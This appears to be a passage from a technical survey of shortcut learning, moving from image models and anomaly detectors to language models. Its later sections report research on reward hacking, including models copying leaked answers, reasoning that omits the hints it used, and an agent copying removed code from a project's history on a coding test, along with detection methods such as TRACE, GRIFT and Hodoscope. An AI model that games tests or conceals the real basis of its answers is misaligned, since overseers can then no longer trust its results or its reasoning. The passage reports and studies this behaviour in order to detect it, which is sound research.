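BiLRP suggested a cause. In two example pairs of COVID-19 scans, the similarity came from text-like marks on both images. The model was right to treat the scans as similar, but for a bad reason. A developer could have discovered this without training a classifier or knowing where each scan came from. But two pairs don't show how common the problem is, and someone still has to choose which pairs to explain.

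### Blaming the learning method

Kauffmann and colleagues then compared three general image models with an ordinary supervised network. They trained classifiers on the three models' representations to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They added a logo to every test picture for the truck task, and for the fish task they kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes.

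| Model | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The explanations fit these results. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity came from a logo in the corner, while SimCLR's and BarlowTwins' came from the trucks. In pictures of fish, all three models relied on the people and hardly responded to the fish.

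Kauffmann and colleagues blame the learning methods more than the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text or a face in a picture often helps it do so. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to match crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle tends to appear in both crops. The network can then solve its training task without learning anything about the fish, and training it on more photographs of the same kind would not necessarily change that.

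This comparison is confounded because CLIP was also trained on different images. An industrial inspection experiment gives better evidence because it changes the model but keeps the data the same.

### Defects that disappear when the pictures improve

An *anomaly detector* learns what normal inputs look like and gives unusual ones a high score. Manufacturers use such detectors because defects are rare and varied. Kauffmann and colleagues examined D2Neighbors, a simple detector that compares a picture x with *N* pictures uⱼ of products without defects:

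score(x) = −(1/γ) log[(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²)]

This is a smoothed version of the squared distance to the nearest normal picture, and γ sets how much the nearest pictures dominate. On five kinds of product, including bottles and pills, the detector's average F1 score was 0.92.

To explain the scores, they rewrote each picture as a sum of wave patterns vₖ, from broad shading to fine grain. The patterns are at right angles to one another and have length 1, so the squared distance splits into one contribution per pattern:

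‖x − u‖² = Σₖ (vₖ · (x − u))²

Most of the relevance was on the actual defects, but a noticeable part was on fine grain in the background. Suppose a defect adds 5 to the score, the grain adds 3, and the detector reports a defect when the score is above 7. The detector catches the defect with a score of 8, but without the grain the score would be 5 and it would miss the defect.

Kauffmann and colleagues removed the grain by shrinking the pictures with a better algorithm, which smooths fine detail. The detector then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though the picture quality had improved. They also tried exponents other than 2 in the distance, and PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector. The table shows the F1 scores.

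| Detector | Original resizing | Smoother resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, first power | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| D2Neighbors, squares | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth power | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| D2Neighbors, squares, with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The three versions of D2Neighbors used the same pictures, so the differences between them come from their design. Higher powers give less weight to many small differences relative to one large one. If a defect changes one pixel by 1 and grain changes 100 pixels by 0.1 each, the grain contributes ten times as much as the defect with the first power, the same amount with squares, and a hundredth as much with the fourth power. The version most sensitive to grain had the best score on the original test.

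The last two rows show the repair, which blurs every picture before it reaches the detector. For CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the internal channels that responded most to text, and accuracy on trucks with the added logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. Repairing the representation can benefit every classifier built on it.

### Two differences that always coincide

Language models also learn mostly from unlabelled text, by predicting the next word. When a developer then trains one to sort texts into fixed classes, most of the earlier methods apply, and so does the problem of data without counterexamples.

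Researchers studied this problem in 2026 by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. The model could classify every training text correctly either by its language or by whether it was code. When they tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it classified the texts by language.

They repeated the experiment with 37 features, such as formal style, lying, or a planted word, which gave 663 usable pairs. For each pair, they measured how strongly the model followed feature *A* instead of feature *B* on texts where the two disagreed. They found that they could give each feature a single number, its *feature strength* s, so that

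preference for A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Strengths estimated without a given pair of features correctly predicted which of the two the model would follow in 92.4% of cases. The figure was 96.5% for *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations.

The reason is easiest to see for probes. Let d_A be the difference in average activations between texts with and without feature *A*, and d_B the same for *B*. If one class has both features and the other has neither, the class averages differ by d_A + d_B, and a simple probe scores texts roughly along this direction. A text with *A* but not *B* lies (d_A − d_B)/2 from the midpoint between the classes, so its score is

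(d_A + d_B) · (d_A − d_B)/2 = (‖d_A‖² − ‖d_B‖²)/2

The probe therefore follows whichever feature changes the activations more, whatever the developer wanted it to detect.

Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and flattery of the user's mistaken beliefs were among the weakest. If the lies used to train a lie detector all share a writing style, the detector will probably learn to detect the style instead, and it could still be perfectly accurate on more texts of the same kind. Larger models did better on the weak features after training, especially on harmful advice.

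Feature strength can help a developer decide which accidental difference to test first, but someone has to think of the difference before measuring it. The strengths also depend on the training method. The rankings for probes and for fully trained models correlated at only 0.63, and describing the intended feature in the prompt usually helped the trained models but barely affected the probes. The researchers had AI carry out most of the work and did not review the code in detail. They estimate about an 80% chance that the overall story is correct.

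### Correct answers from a leak

Software can check the answers to mathematics problems, but these answers don't fall into fixed classes. The answers to a thousand problems may all be different, so the frequency of each prediction means little. A developer can still collect the model's correct answers and investigate whether it reached them in different ways.

Developers often train language models by rewarding correct final answers, however the model reached them. If the data accidentally reveal the answers, the model can learn to copy them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and in this case it is a kind of Clever Hans behaviour.

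A model's written reasoning may not state the real cause of its answer. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), correct hints improved accuracy, but models often mentioned a plain hint in fewer than 10% of cases. When the hint was an equation to work out, they mentioned it in over 80%. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined 10,276 answers from 12 models, all influenced by a hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures depend on who judges the reasoning, since a second procedure gave an average of 82.6%.

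Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, deliberately leaked each answer by putting it in front of its problem, where it looked like a problem number. In one problem, a horse on a chessboard earns and spends carrots. In its reasoning, the model calculates a profit of 2 carrots, then concludes that the answer is 0, the number in front of the problem.

The TRACE method cuts a model's reasoning short at several points and makes the model answer immediately. A model that copies a leaked answer can answer correctly from the start, while one that solves the problem needs most of its reasoning. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of reasoning kept. For a model with 3 billion parameters, TRACE detected copied answers to mathematics problems with an F1 score close to 1, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger model that read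 the reasoning. On programming problems, the F1 scores were about 0.6 for TRACE and below 0.1 for the larger model.

To find the leak itself, they then trained a model on data in which about a quarter of the problems had a leaked answer, sorted its responses into two clusters by TRACE score, and asked another language model to compare the clusters. The second model correctly identified the leak as the numbers in front of the problems. However, they had already told it in the instructions that cheating cases typically have hints at the beginning, so this is weaker evidence of discovery than it seems.

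A model can also answer early for a legitimate reason, such as an easy problem. Wang, Joshi and colleagues kept mainly hard problems, so mistaking this for undesired behaviour is less likely in their experiments than in ordinary use. They also warn that the method is poorly suited to multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the answer and write the reasoning afterwards.

TRACE requires information about which answers earn the reward. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfLens, which works without it. ConfLens measures how confident the model is in its next word when it is forced to answer, whatever that word is. On three small models, ConfLens was about as good as TRACE for mathematics, better for programming, and roughly 15 times as fast.

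### Clustering the model's internal response

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, come closer to the clustering methods for classifiers. Their method, GRIFT, starts from the loss on a response *y* to a problem *x*:

L(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is a sum over every token of the response, including the reasoning. GRIFT calculates how this loss would change with small adjustments to five layers of the model, compresses the result to 1,024 numbers, and scales it to length 1. K-means then sorts these fingerprints into two clusters. A reader looks at the 16 responses closest to the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the responses that use the shortcut. In the experiments, the reader was a strong language model that was not told what the leak was.

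Influence embeddings, which also use gradients, were almost zero for all confidently correct answers. GRIFT probably avoids this because a model rarely predicts every word in its reasoning with full confidence, and because scaling the gradients preserves the direction of even small ones.

Wang, Pham and colleagues tested which of the model's answers depended on the leak by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one. The table gives F1 scores for mathematics at four points in training, using clusters of three kinds of vector.

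| Training step | GRIFT | Internal activations | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

By step 20, the model was using the leak for 92% of its answers. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it could no longer separate the few honest answers from the rest. As with heatmaps, clustering works best while the model uses the shortcut on only some inputs.

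The reader was good at telling which cluster was better, but not at judging individual answers. At one point in the programming experiment, it accepted as honest every example it read from the better cluster, but the intervention test accepted only 55% of that cluster and 8.5% of the other.

Even so, the clusters were good enough to improve training. The model initially solved 30.5% of the mathematics problems without depending on the leak. Further training on the correct answers that GRIFT accepted raised this to 37.1%, while training on randomly chosen correct answers raised it to 32.0%. A model trained without any leaks reached 48.4%, so much of the damage remained.

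### Actions without classes or answers

Language models that work as agents are harder to group, because they may take hundreds of actions on one task, such as searching files or running commands. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, have a language model summarise each action and its likely purpose in two short lines, leaving out names specific to the project. They convert the summaries to vectors, place them on a two-dimensional map, and compare groups of agents. For group *g*, the score at a point *p* on the map is

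Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − average of f(p) over the other groups

where f is the density of a group's actions around that point. A high score marks something that one group does unusually often, and a person then reads a few of those actions.

Unlike the leaks above, one of the faults this exposed was new. In Commit0, a programming test, agents have to rewrite code that the test's creators removed. Zhong and colleagues compared the models on the test and noticed a cluster of actions in which one of them, MiniMax-M2.5, searched the project's history. The history still contained the original code, and the agent was copying it. After the creators removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

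Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks and that each of these models lost two. Chance could explain a two-task drop for any one of them, but it is unlikely to explain MiniMax-M2.5's drop of five tasks.

A language model asked to look for suspicious behaviour might have missed this. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another programming test, it labelled the action routine and identified the problem only after reading a report about it. A reviewer using the map found the first clear case of cheating within about four actions on each of three tests, compared with averages of 6, 91 and 29 when choosing actions at random.

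The groups replace a classifier's fixed classes, so the choice of groups determines what a reviewer can find. An unusual cluster may just reflect a different way of working, and a fault in a single run may not form a cluster. If every model had searched the history equally often, comparing them would not have revealed the searches.
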